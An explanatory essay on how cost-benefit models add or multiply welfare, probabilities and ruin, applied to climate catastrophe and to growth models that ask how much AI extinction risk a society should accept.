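# Adding or multiplying welfare and ruin in cost-benefit models of catastrophe

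## What is added and what is multiplied in a model of catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis compares courses of action by putting their good and bad effects on a common scale and totalling them. Governments use it for roads, hospitals and regulations. Under HM Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), British officials estimate the main social costs and benefits of each option in pounds and subtract the costs from the benefits. Since at least the 1970s, economists have also applied the method to pollutants and technologies that could bring down the society using them. Such a model must combine gains, losses, probabilities and dates into one number, and at several points its builder must choose between adding and multiplying. These choices change which policy the model recommends, sometimes greatly.

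### The basic terms

Analysts usually include risk in an appraisal as an expected value. They multiply each possible cost by its probability and add the results, so a 1 percent chance of losing £1 million has an expected cost of £10,000. HM Treasury also describes simpler measures, such as the cost that only one in ten comparable projects exceeds, but warns that these often miss rare and extreme outcomes like a pandemic. A one-in-ten cut-off excludes a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening, so an analyst who wants to count it has to state its probability and multiply its cost by that figure.

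Money is a poor measure of large stakes, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Expected utility theory therefore replaces amounts of money with utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An even chance of consuming 1 unit or 4 units averages 2.5 units, but if utility is the logarithm of consumption, the gamble is only as good as consuming 2 units for certain.

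In models that run over time, the basic quantity is period utility, u(c), the welfare from consuming c in one period. A common form is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ, risk aversion, determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility. At γ = 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units, the next doubling adds 0.25, and the total gain never exceeds 1, however much consumption grows. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a set of models of growth and extinction risk from AI, assigns death a utility of zero and chooses ū so that being alive has positive utility.

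γ may have too many roles in standard appraisals. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, identify four. The parameter sets how far society wants to even out consumption over time, how much it saves as a precaution, how much it dislikes risky projects, and how much it dislikes inequality between people alive at the same date. Freeman and Groom see no theoretical reason why a single parameter should fit all four, but keep it for convenience.

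Discounting gives later effects less weight. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit of £1,000 five years from now is worth £842 today. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds that rate from three parts. Pure time preference (θ), which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later, adds 0.5 percentage points. An allowance for catastrophic risk adds 1 point. The remaining 2 points reflect expected growth of 2 percent a year with γ = 1, since people who will be richer gain less from each extra pound.

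Ruin is an irreversible outcome, such as extinction, after which no further value accrues. The hazard rate is the probability of ruin per period, given survival so far; δ is the hazard from using AI and μ is the background hazard from everything else. The probability of surviving several periods is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, a society has a 98 percent chance (0.99 × 0.99) of surviving two years, an 82 percent chance of surviving twenty and a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. The continuous-time formula, S(T) = e^(−δT), gives nearly the same figures.

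The running example comes from Jones. A society can use an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. The benefit is deliberately generous, since American growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for the past century and a half. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and chose it to make the trade-off visible. Twenty years of use would multiply consumption by almost seven if humanity survived, but the chance of extinction over that period would be 18 percent. These numbers alone are not enough to decide whether the society should use the AI.

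### Five places to add or multiply

A model of catastrophe combines quantities in five places, and both operations are available at each.

| Where quantities combine | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Across possible outcomes | p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ | x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ |
| Across periods | u₁ + u₂ | [1 − e^(−εu₁) × e^(−εu₂)] / ε |
| Between ruin and later value | G − pL | (1 − p) × V |
| Between harm and income | u(c) − D | u((1 − d) × c) |
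| In wealth, from round to round | W + x | W × (1 + r) |

Possible outcomes are mutually exclusive, and each has a probability p and a value x. Multiplying each x by its p and adding the results gives the expected value (or expected utility, if the x's are utilities). The geometric mean comes from raising each x to the power p and multiplying the results. For the even chance of 1 or 4 units, the sum is 2.5 and the product is 2, which matches the result from logarithmic utility above. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a planner who multiplies amounts ranks gambles the same way as one who adds log utilities. Any chance of a zero outcome makes the whole product zero. Jones's models avoid this problem because they give death its own utility instead of treating it as a life with no consumption.

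Unlike outcomes, periods are lived through one after another, until ruin stops the sequence. Most models add up the utilities of the periods. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) instead uses multiplicative preferences, a product-like form in which ε measures the planner's aversion to risk over total welfare across time. If each period has a utility of 1 and ε = 0.1, ten periods count for 6.3 and twenty for only 8.6, so the planner prefers ten periods for certain to a coin flip between twenty and none.

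Ruin can enter as a loss with a price on it. A fixed-loss model takes the gains G and subtracts the probability of ruin times a set loss L: gains worth 50, with a 1 percent chance of a loss worth 1,000, come to 40. A survival-weighted model has no separate L. It takes the continuation value V, the expected welfare of all later periods, and multiplies it by the chance of being there to enjoy it. Stretched over many periods this becomes the formula in Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, a study of how extinction risk affects patience:

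Σ (1 − M)^t × u(cₜ),

where M is the yearly hazard of extinction. If period utility is always 1 and M is 1 percent, the sum is 100, as if the society had a century of welfare coming to it for certain.

When a catastrophe leaves people alive but worse off, a model has to relate the harm to their income. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) compared two ways of doing this for global warming. The multiplicative form reduces consumption by a fraction d, which suits harms that money can offset, such as higher food prices or a greater need for air conditioning. The additive form subtracts an amount D from total welfare, which suits damage to health or biodiversity. Suppose that people today would give up 2 percent of their income to avoid some harm, and that their descendants are twenty times richer. Under Weitzman's multiplicative form, which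 has γ = 2, the descendants would also give up 2 percent. Under the additive form they would give up about 29 percent, because they have plenty of consumption and the harm lowers their welfare by just as much.

Wealth can grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. An income of 100 that gains 10 a year reaches 300 after twenty years, while one that gains 10 percent a year reaches 673. Growth in the running case compounds like the second income. With compounding, uncertainty about the growth rate also changes the average outcome. Freeman and Groom give the example of a project whose yearly benefits start at £1 and then, with equal probability, either grow at 2.3 percent or shrink at 0.38 percent a year for a hundred years. The benefits end near £10 or near 68 pence, an average of about £5.35, while steady growth at the midpoint rate would have given £2.61. Although the average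 is more than five times the starting value, there is an even chance of finishing below £1. The dispute over ergodicity is about whether a planner should go by the average over possible outcomes or by the growth of a single history.

### How the standard model combines them

These choices are separate, and the standard model of welfare under a risk of ruin mixes them. Known as discounted expected utility, it values a plan at

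Σ e^(−θt) × S(t) × u(cₜ).

The model adds welfare across possible outcomes and across periods, but it multiplies each period's welfare by the probability of reaching that period. In most applications, consumption also compounds.

Multiplying a period's welfare by the probability of surviving to it needs no separate assumption, because it follows from adding welfare across periods and then taking the expected value across possible histories. Each history has ruin in a different year, and its total welfare is the sum of the period utilities up to that year, with zero afterwards. The expected value is the sum of these totals, each weighted by its probability. The welfare of year 20 appears in every history that lasts that long and in no other. In the running case, those histories have a combined probability of 82 percent, so the welfare of year 20 enters the expected value multiplied by 0.82.

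A modeller can therefore change one choice and leave the others alone. Bommier and colleagues change how periods are combined. Their planner still maximises an expected value and still faces a hazard rate, but no longer adds up period utilities. They point out that the usual model is neutral towards risk over total welfare. This is true even when γ is high, because γ affects only the curvature of utility within a period, and the period utilities are still added. Weitzman's comparison changes only how harm is combined with income.

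Notation makes the multiplication harder to see, because adding discount rates is equivalent to multiplying discount factors: e^(−θt) × e^(−μt) = e^(−(θ+μ)t). HM Treasury, for example, adds one percentage point for catastrophic risk to half a point for pure time preference. The added point multiplies a project's benefits by roughly another 0.99 for every year of delay, just as a 1 percent hazard of ruin would.

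### Why "multiplicative" can mean more caution or less

In this literature, a model called "multiplicative" may give catastrophe either more or less weight than an additive one. In their work on climate collapse, Bommier and colleagues calibrated an additive and a multiplicative planner to behave alike in an economy where pollution carried no danger. Once pollution raised the hazard of collapse, the multiplicative planner favored much stricter controls. In Weitzman's comparison, the multiplicative model gives catastrophe less weight, provided that people are growing richer, because it assumes their wealth reduces the harm.

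Survival weighting alone has two opposing effects on the case for caution. Ruin destroys the whole continuation value, which strengthens the case, but a high hazard also makes that value smaller, which weakens it. Growiec and Prettner stress the second effect, arguing that people who expect extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. This holds for small improvements. With a constant period utility of 1 and no other discounting, cutting a permanent hazard from 1 percent to 0.9 percent adds 11 to expected welfare, while cutting it from 10 percent to 9.9 percent adds only 0.1. But a measure that nearly removes the danger adds more when the initial hazard is higher. Cutting the hazard to 0.1 percent adds 900 for a society that starts at 1 percent and 990 for one that starts at 10 percent. The paradox therefore applies to small reductions in a risk that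 otherwise persists, and gives no reason to neglect measures that would nearly eliminate it.

Even the sign of the adjustment to the discount rate depends on the kind of catastrophe being modelled. Freeman and Groom explain that the rate should fall if society might survive in great poverty, because saving on its behalf is then unusually valuable, but rise if society might cease to exist, because saving for it is then futile. The Treasury's one-point allowance has never distinguished these cases. Three of the four studies behind the original 2003 figure used the death rates of individuals, and the fourth used the perceived risk of human extinction. Freeman and Groom conclude that part of the allowance may have the wrong sign, unless extinction is imminent or the mortality of individuals belongs in a social discount rate.

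## What changes when ruin erases all later value instead of counting as one fixed loss?

Suppose a society is deciding whether to use the AI of the running example for one more year. An analyst with a fixed-loss model estimates the gain from that year's growth and subtracts 1 percent of L. For a century of use, the analyst adds up a hundred such entries. A survival-weighted model starts instead from V(t), the value of being alive at date t with the future still open:

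V(t) = u(c(t)) + β(1 − δ)V(t+1).

The discount factor β is the weight on next period's welfare relative to this period's, and 1 − δ is the chance of surviving to the next period. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this equation for a single extinction risk that society can pay to reduce, and notes that β can include extinction risks from other sources.

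### The hazard acts as a discount rate

V(t+1) obeys the same equation one period later. Substituting it in once gives

V(0) = u(c(0)) + β(1 − δ)u(c(1)) + β²(1 − δ)²V(2),

and repeating the step without end gives

V(0) = Σ [β(1 − δ)]^t × u(c(t)).

The discount factor and the annual survival probability affect expected welfare only through their product. With a period utility of 1 and a 1 percent hazard, expected welfare is 100 for a society with no pure time preference. Adding pure time preference of about 1 percent lowers the weight on next year from 0.99 to 0.9801 and cuts expected welfare to about 50.

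The result comes from research on individual lives. Economists usually trace it to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, and Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, sets out the derivation in continuous time. A life of length T has utility ∫₀ᵀ α(t)u(c(t))dt, where α(t) is the weight that impatience leaves on age t. Averaging over all possible dates of death weights each age by the chance of reaching it, just as it did for year 20 of the running example, and gives

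∫ s(t)α(t)u(c(t))dt,

where s(t) is the probability of being alive at age t. The combined weight s(t)α(t) falls at a rate equal to the death rate plus the rate of time preference. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a version with separate periods, leaves out impatience altogether, so that survival probabilities do all the discounting.

Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, applied similar reasoning to a whole society. Cropper models a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts consumption to zero, either temporarily, as radioactive pollution from a power plant might, or permanently. Cropper describes a permanent catastrophe as "tantamount to truncating the planning horizon".

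Growiec and Prettner's paradox about impatience and extinction rests on treating the hazard as a discount rate. Unlike impatience, which is a fixed feature of the planner's preferences, the hazard may depend on what society does. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, model a climate catastrophe whose hazard rises with the stock of greenhouse gases. Firms and households take the hazard as given because none of them can change it alone, so emissions climb to the highest level that is economically worthwhile. A planner who uses the same discount rate formula but recognizes that emissions drive the hazard ends emissions completely at a finite date.

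### The loss is whatever would have followed

Multiplying out the bracket in the recursion makes it look like a fixed-loss model:

V(t) = u(c(t)) + βV(t+1) − δ × βV(t+1).

The last term is a probability times a loss. So the survival-weighted model does contain an L, but the modeller is not free to choose it. It equals the discounted continuation value, and it has to be worked out again for every period. (If some people survive the catastrophe, the loss is the gap between the continuation value and the value of life afterwards, which Tsur and Zemel include as a separate term.)

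This loss grows as society prospers. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones starts from a standard American valuation of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times annual consumption per person. If today's consumption is set at 1, a year of life therefore has a utility of 6. Twenty years of 10 percent growth would raise this to 7.9 if γ = 1, or to 6.85 if γ = 2, in which case it can never exceed 7.

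These increases look modest because extra consumption adds less and less utility. They are much larger when measured by what people would pay. With γ = 1, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 7.9 years of consumption, and with γ = 2 it rises from 6 to 46. Consumption itself is almost seven times higher in both cases, so the value in dollars rises even more. Fixing L in dollars therefore causes a much larger error than fixing it in units of utility.

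Evidence on health spending fits a rising value of life. Americans have devoted a growing share of their resources to health over the past half century. Hall and Jones's *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* shows that standard preferences predict this, because they make health spending rise faster than income. *The Value of Health and Longevity* adds that health improvements are worth more to a larger, richer and already healthier society. By the same reasoning, such a society has more to lose from extinction. A rising hazard has the opposite effect, and could make L fall even while incomes rise.

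### What goes wrong when a fixed loss is added up for many years

Repeating the one-year calculation over a long horizon introduces one error that overstates the technology's danger and two that understate it.

Adding the yearly risks counts the same extinction more than once. At 1 percent a year, the sum reaches 100 percent after a century and 200 percent after two. That sum would be the expected number of extinctions if humanity could recover from each one, but extinction can happen only once, so the risk in year 50 matters only if humanity survives the first 49 years. Counting a loss of 1 percent of L every year for a century overstates the expected loss by more than half.

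| Years of use | Yearly risks added | Probability of ruin | Expected years of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% | 18.0 |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 39.1 |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 62.8 |
| 200 | 200% | 86.6% | 85.7 |

The last column concerns the gains. An analyst who totals a century of benefits credits society with 100 years of them, including years that come after ruin in many possible histories. Counting a year's benefits only if humanity lives through that year leaves an expected 62.8 years of benefits. The overstatement is worse when benefits grow, because the largest ones come last and are the least likely to arrive. If benefits rise by 2 percent a year, the expected total is only 53 percent of the unweighted one. An analyst can still credit the full century and subtract L for ruin, but only if L includes the benefits that ruin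 would destroy and therefore shrinks as the century runs out.

With constant gains and a constant L, these two errors nearly cancel. Suppose a technology yields a gain of 1 each year, the annual risk of ruin is 1%, and L is 90. The simple sum over a century is 100 − 90 = 10. Correcting both errors gives 62.8 − 57.1 = 5.7. Correcting only the double counting gives 43, and correcting only the benefits gives −27. Each year's gain and expected loss need almost the same survival weight, so omitting it from gains and losses alike changes the size of the total but not its sign. Correcting only one error may therefore make the estimate less accurate than correcting neither.

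The error of holding L fixed while the stakes grow has no such offset, and it can lead to the wrong decision as well as the wrong total. In Jones's calibration, a year of AI use brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent, since a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the hazard is 1 percent. If L stays at 6, the AI is worth using every year. If L rises with income, the expected loss eventually exceeds 10 percent and the planner stops using the AI, at a date that depends heavily on γ.

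### Why the zero point of utility matters

In a model without ruin, adding a constant to period utility changes no decision, because every plan gains the same amount. When plans differ in their chances of survival, the same constant adds more to the safer plan, so the modeller must decide how much better life is than death.

With γ = 2, period utility is ū − 1/c. If the modeller leaves out ū, life at today's consumption (c = 1) has a utility of −1, while death has a utility of zero. A 1 percent chance of extinction then raises expected utility from −1 to −0.99. A ū above 1 prevents this, but its size still matters. Take a gamble that permanently raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a single 1 percent risk of ruin. With ū = 7, the gamble raises expected utility from 6 to 6.03, so the planner accepts. With ū = 15 and the same consumption, risk and γ, it lowers expected utility from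 14 to 13.95, so the planner refuses.

Modellers have set the zero of welfare at different levels. Jones chooses ū to match what Americans pay to reduce risks to their own lives. Bommier and colleagues put zero at the welfare of life after a collapse, which need not mean extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum, assuming that anyone below it dies.

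That last choice has large consequences. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. Growiec and Prettner's planner is therefore very cautious. If AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (The paper's table gives the probability as 0.0028, misprinted in the text as 0.0028 percent.) Changing only the zero point, so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, raises the cutoff to about 16 percent.

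The figure of 6 has better support because it comes from valuations that governments already use for small risks of death. It may still be too low for extinction, since those valuations cover only the people exposed to the risk, not future generations. The clearer remedy is to add the welfare of future people explicitly to the continuation value. Jones does this in the spending model by including one future generation as large as the present one, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss from extinction and raises the best level of spending on AI safety from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

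### When a fixed loss is good enough

For a single decision, the two models can be identical. In *Life and Growth*, an earlier paper by Jones, a person chooses once between no research and research that raises consumption but might be fatal. If π is the chance of death and U is the utility of the higher consumption, the survival-weighted value is (1 − π)U. This equals U − πU, which is a fixed-loss model with L = U.

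Over several periods, the models stay close while the cumulative risk is small and L is near the continuation value. After ten years at 1 percent a year, adding the risks gives 10 percent, while the true cumulative risk is 9.6 percent. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about the hazard. A single fixed loss can also give the right answer over a century if it is chosen well. If utility is 1 a year for a hundred years and nothing follows, a 1 percent annual risk of ruin lowers expected welfare from 100 to 62.8. Multiplying a loss of 58.7 by the 63.4 percent chance of ruin and subtracting the result from 100 gives the same answer. But 58.7 is the average welfare remaining when ruin occurs, and the analyst has to do the survival-weighted calculation to find it.

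The simpler model is also easier to check. Multiplying a 1 percent risk of death by a loss of $10 million gives $100,000 per person, which exceeds annual American GDP per person of about $85,000. Readers can dispute the probability or the loss without having to forecast consumption for centuries. The spending model leads to a similar conclusion but requires more assumptions. Jones assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, when the 40-year-old has only 30 years left, so he lowers the loss to $7.5 million. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk. The optimal budget is still very large, as the quick calculation suggested.

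A fixed loss may also stand for something other than lost welfare. In Michielsen's (2013) *Environmental catastrophes under time-inconsistent preferences*, each generation's objective is discounted utility minus ξ times the probability that an environmental catastrophe ever happens. Each generation subtracts this penalty only once, which avoids double counting. The penalty comes on top of any damage to consumption and does not depend on when the catastrophe happens. Michielsen's reasons include the value people place on the existence of a species or a wild place, and the difficulty of compensating future generations for losing one. Some survey evidence supports ignoring the date. One study found no appreciable difference between what people would pay to prevent environmental damage 60 years away and 150 years away. Discounting at 3 percent would reduce a loss in 150 years to about 1 percent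 of its undiscounted weight.

The drawback of this approach is that generations disagree about the same choice. Suppose ξ is 100 and the next generation can gain 2 units of utility by raising the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. The gain exceeds that generation's expected loss of 1.5. If the present generation gives its successors' utility half weight, it counts the gain as only 1, which is less than the expected loss, and wants them to refrain. In the survival-weighted model, β shrinks the successors' gain and their expected loss by the same proportion, so the two generations agree. Michielsen finds that the disagreement can defeat the purpose of the charge. When a pollutant is abundant and hard to replace, each generation expects later ones to keep polluting, concludes that its own restraint would achieve little, and pollutes too.

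## How much extinction risk do growth models of AI accept?

In the running example, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Jones finds that a society should accept this trade-off for forty years, or for less than three, depending on the value of γ. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the society should refuse it altogether. Jones circulated these results in 2023 and published them as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In the paper's simple model, a planner chooses how long to run the AI. In its richer model, the planner decides once whether to adopt it, and the extinction risk comes all at once.

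### Choosing how long to run the AI

Jones compresses the simple model into a single moment. The planner picks a number of years T, the growth and the risk of all those years arrive immediately, and any survivors consume the resulting amount forever. Up to a constant, expected welfare is

W(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and g is the growth rate under AI. The constant contains population and the discount rate, and neither affects the best T.

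Running the AI a little longer raises consumption at the rate g, which adds g × c × u'(c) to utility. It also puts a fraction δ of the survivors' whole utility at risk, which costs δ × u(c). The planner stops when the two are equal:

g × c × u'(c) = δ × u(c), or v(c) = g/δ.

The left side of the second equation, v(c), is the value of a year of life, and the right side, g/δ, is the growth that society gets per unit of extinction risk. In the running example, v(c) is initially 6 and g/δ is 10, so the planner starts the AI. As consumption grows, v(c) rises, because each further year of running the AI puts a richer world at risk for extra consumption that adds less to welfare. The planner switches the AI off when v(c) reaches 10.

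How soon that happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c must rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and consumption must rise by only 57 percent.

| γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of use | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

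At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a hazard of 1.67 percent a year (10 divided by 6), and Jones notes that reasonable uncertainty about the risk surely includes both 1 and 2 percent.

The forty-year gamble looks less attractive measured in utility than in consumption. It offers a two-thirds chance of a utility of 10, so its expected utility is 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. A planner with log utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise expected utility by 12 percent.

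A safer AI can make this planner accept more total risk. With log utility and 10 percent growth, the stopping rule gives T = 1/δ − 60. Halving the annual hazard to 0.5 percent extends use from 40 years to 140 and raises the cumulative probability of extinction from 33 to 50 percent. That probability approaches 63 percent as the hazard approaches zero. With γ = 2, the planner also runs the AI for longer when the hazard is lower, but the cumulative risk does not exceed 5.5 percent at any hazard.

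### Deciding once whether to adopt it

The richer model replaces the annual hazard with a single probability of extinction at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest probability that the planner would accept instead of guessing the hazard, and readers can compare that maximum with their own estimates.

Let r be the effective discount rate, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate (θ − b + m). Births lower it because the planner counts everyone alive at each date. With today's consumption and population set at 1, and γ above 1, welfare is

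U = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is the welfare of living at the ceiling of utility forever. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which faster growth closes sooner. A planner adopts the AI if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) exceeds U(without AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Jones assumes growth of 2 percent without AI, a death rate of 1 percent a year and θ − b of 1 percent, so r is 2 percent. For γ = 2, ū is 7. Welfare is then 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with 10 percent growth. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

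Jones then varies the benefits of AI. In the most extreme case, AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. In another, it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
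| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little utility when γ is 2, because utility has a ceiling and is already only 8.3 below it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

Longer lives have a much larger effect because γ limits how much a year can be worth but not how many years people live. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive. Halving mortality cuts r from 2 to 1.5 percent, so even if every year had the same utility, welfare would rise by a third and the planner would accept a risk of 25 percent. Lower mortality accounts for most of the 29 percent cutoff. If AI halved mortality and left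 growth at 2 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 25.8 percent.

Part of the effect comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. He checks this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed span. Doubling the span doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who does not discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

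Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. Jones lowers θ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent and assumes infinite consumption. If mortality does not improve, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys more value. If mortality halves, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. In that case, adopting AI cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on half a percentage point of extra population growth continuing almost forever, so it seems a weak basis for judging real extinction risks.

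### What survival weighting does and what curvature does

Jones's planner multiplies welfare by the chance of survival and also has a curved utility function. To separate the two effects, suppose an analyst keeps the utility function but fixes the loss from ruin at 6 units of utility, its value today. The survival weights on gains and losses cancel, so at a hazard of 1 percent the analyst stops when the yearly gain in utility falls to 0.06. The table compares this rule with Jones's at the same hazard. It also includes linear utility (γ = 0), again with a year of life worth 6 today.

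| γ | Years of use if the loss stays at 6 | Years of use if the loss is the continuation value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | No limit | 40 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Survival weighting cannot restrain a planner with linear utility. Consumption grows at 10 percent while the chance of survival shrinks at 1 percent, so expected welfare keeps rising even as extinction becomes almost certain. With log utility, the planner stops after forty years because the loss from extinction grows over time. If that loss were constant, the planner would never stop. At γ = 2 or 3, the curvature of utility accounts for nearly all of the planner's restraint, because the gains from growth fade before the loss has grown much.

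The pattern is similar for the one-time decision. An analyst who fixes the loss at the welfare of the path without AI would accept a risk of 5.1 percent at γ = 2, compared with Jones's 4.9 percent. With near-log utility and 10 percent growth, the figures are 54 and 35 percent. With near-log utility and infinite consumption, the same analyst would adopt an AI that is certain to kill everyone. Infinite consumption is about fifteen times as valuable as the path without AI, so subtracting that path's welfare once still leaves a large surplus. The survival-weighted model avoids this absurd result because it counts the benefits of AI only if people survive.

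The caution that readers often take from Jones's paper comes mostly from setting γ to 2 or more. Because the model multiplies welfare by the probability of survival, certain extinction is never worth accepting, but a 93 percent risk of it can be.

### How other models of AI treat ruin

In the later paper on spending to make AI safer, Jones also multiplies the future by the probability of survival, but the risk strikes only once and the value of the future is a single calibrated number, 180 years of consumption. In practice the calculation works like a fixed-loss model with a well-chosen L. If s is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk, the best level satisfies

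s / (1 − s) = η × δ × 180,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, which Jones regards as low values, the right side is 1.8 percent. The full model gives the 15.8 percent of GDP reported above, because it assumes that spending is more effective.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different parameter values, drawing the extinction risk from between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

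*The Economics of p(doom)* uses survival weighting throughout, and its cutoffs are very low because Growiec and Prettner set the zero of utility at bare subsistence. With growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and γ = 1.5, their planner accepts an AI that is certain to cause extinction at a known date only if that date is at least 196 years away. At that discount rate, the years after year 196 carry 0.28 percent of the weight on the future. This matches the immediate extinction risk the planner would accept, because faster growth is worth about 0.28 percent of total welfare in either case. With log utility, the planner accepts an immediate risk of 45 percent, or certain extinction after 42 years.

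Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk. Their figures support this for log utility, where lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the highest acceptable risk from 34 to 88 percent. But at γ = 1.5, where utility is bounded, the same change lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. A patient planner then has less reason to risk extinction for faster growth, since ordinary growth will bring utility close to its upper bound anyway.

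The highest cutoff comes from a model that leaves out consumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies at launch, so the cutoff is 97 percent. This model also multiplies the benefit by the survival probability, and the benefit is large because years of life add up without limit. If AI adds only 20 years to the original 40, the cutoff falls to 33 percent. With Bostrom's original mortality rates, discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the cutoff from 97 to about 44 percent.

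On LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that such a calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it to support acceleration. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out separately. That is a fair defence, but the 97 percent figure still has little bearing on policy, because most people also care whether humanity continues.

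*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. It reports the probability of catastrophe separately from the value of the services customers receive, rather than combining them through a fixed loss or survival-weighted welfare. In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Doing much more safety research cuts this to 8 percent and reduces the value of the services customers receive over five years by 13 percent. Gan leaves readers to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. By Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2, an 8 percent risk is too high if AI brings only faster growth but acceptable if AI also halves mortality.

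*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how humans might lose control of AI, treats extinction as a fixed loss of between $487 trillion and $600 trillion. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, and the higher is from an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. Jones's $10 million per life would put the loss at about $3,400 trillion for the United States alone. An analyst who used the report's figures would therefore accept far more risk than Jones's planner.

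### Objections and extensions

In Jones's simple model, consumption stops growing once the AI is off. This overstates the AI's benefit, because much of the growth it brings would have come later without it. If consumption instead grows by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and the planner discounts at 2 percent, a year of AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and ruin destroys a future in which consumption would have kept growing. With log utility and a 1 percent hazard, the planner turns the AI off after 10 years instead of 40, at a cumulative risk of 9.5 percent. With γ = 2, the planner never turns it on. Jones's richer model already includes ordinary growth, so its cutoffs don't need this correction.

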